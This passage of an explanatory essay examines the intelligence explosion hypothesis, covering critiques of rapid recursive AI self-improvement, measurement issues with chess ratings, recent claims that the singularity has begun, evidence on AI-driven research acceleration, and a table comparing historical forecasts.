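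In some problems, such as looking ahead in chess, the work also grows too fast for any computer to keep up. Walsh admits that AI programs can often avoid this difficulty by looking for good answers instead of perfect ones, but says that some problems are hard to solve even approximately. It is unclear whether designing a better machine is one of them, since the designer only has to improve on itself, not build the best possible machine.

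### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that defenders of the hypothesis make very strong claims about growth without giving correspondingly strong evidence. He points out that good ideas become harder to find, that slow steps hold up fast ones, that resources and physical laws limit growth, and that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance.

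As evidence about ideas, he cites economists who found that doubling chip density every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. That increase built up over roughly 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 15% more research than the one before. If designers' thinking speed doubled each time, a 15% rise in difficulty would hardly slow them down. With d at 1.15 and k at 2, the formula gives a total of 4.7 years instead of 4.

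The value of k is doubtful because denser chips no longer bring much higher clock rates. The 15% is also an average over decades when engineers were far from physical limits, and each doubling may get much harder as they approach those limits.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a graph of computer chess ratings since the 1980s. The ratings rose in almost a straight line for over 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of the programs both grew exponentially. If intelligence depends on computing power and program efficiency in the same way, a machine will improve by only a fixed amount each time it doubles its resources.

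But the line is straight partly because of how chess strength is measured. Every 400 points on the Elo scale multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten, so when a rating rises steadily, that ratio grows exponentially. Walsh and Chalmers both acknowledge that measures of intelligence in general have this problem. Growth that looks explosive on one scale can look steady on another, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Measuring how long each improvement takes avoids the problem, because elapsed time does not depend on the scale.

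### Has the loop started?

Some leaders of AI companies say the singularity has already begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had started that year. But Altman also described the change as a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Chalmers notes that people use "singularity" loosely, for any accelerating technological change with unpredictable consequences. Altman's description fits that sense better than Good's.

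The loop can sustain itself only if AI speeds up AI research and each generation raises research speed by more than the next improvement grows in difficulty. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The cause matters because companies can also speed up progress by buying more chips and hiring more people. Even a twofold acceleration due to AI would be only one step, and researchers would need to see further steps to know whether the loop was sustaining itself. In the same month, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback was not yet strong enough to do so.

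Neither finding rules out a smaller effect. Programmers' gains with AI tools suggest there may be one, though ordinary programming is only a rough guide to AI research.

Recent arguments for rapid progress rely less on speed than Yudkowsky's 1996 essay did. The imaginary AutomatedCorp has more and better researchers as well as faster ones, and Davidson's estimate of progress without new hardware depends on better software. Neither argument requires a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, and Solomonoff's equations would work even if machines thought no faster than people.

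| Version | What drives progress | Role of thinking speed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Skill at designing machines | None | Ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000 |
| Solomonoff | Number of machine researchers and the price of computing | None | A community 100 times as large by about 2036, if the software is ready |
| Vinge | Superhuman intelligence | Makes progress faster | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 |
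| Yudkowsky's 1996 essay | Speed of the designers' thinking | Drives the whole loop | 2021 |
| Kurzweil | Long-term trends in technology | Not essential | About 2045 |
| Chalmers | Intelligence and skill at design | Shortens the wait for superintelligence | Human-level AI more likely than not before 2100 |

Good's predicted date and the one in Yudkowsky's essay have both passed. In 2010, Chalmers warned against forecasts based on hardware trends because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040. In informal polls in 2012 and 2013, AI researchers gave an even chance of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2050.

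Even if machines reach human-level intelligence, an intelligence explosion might not follow. In a 2017 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, 29% of respondents thought the argument for an explosion was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% put the chance at about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. They responded before language models could do much useful programming, so researchers today might well answer differently.
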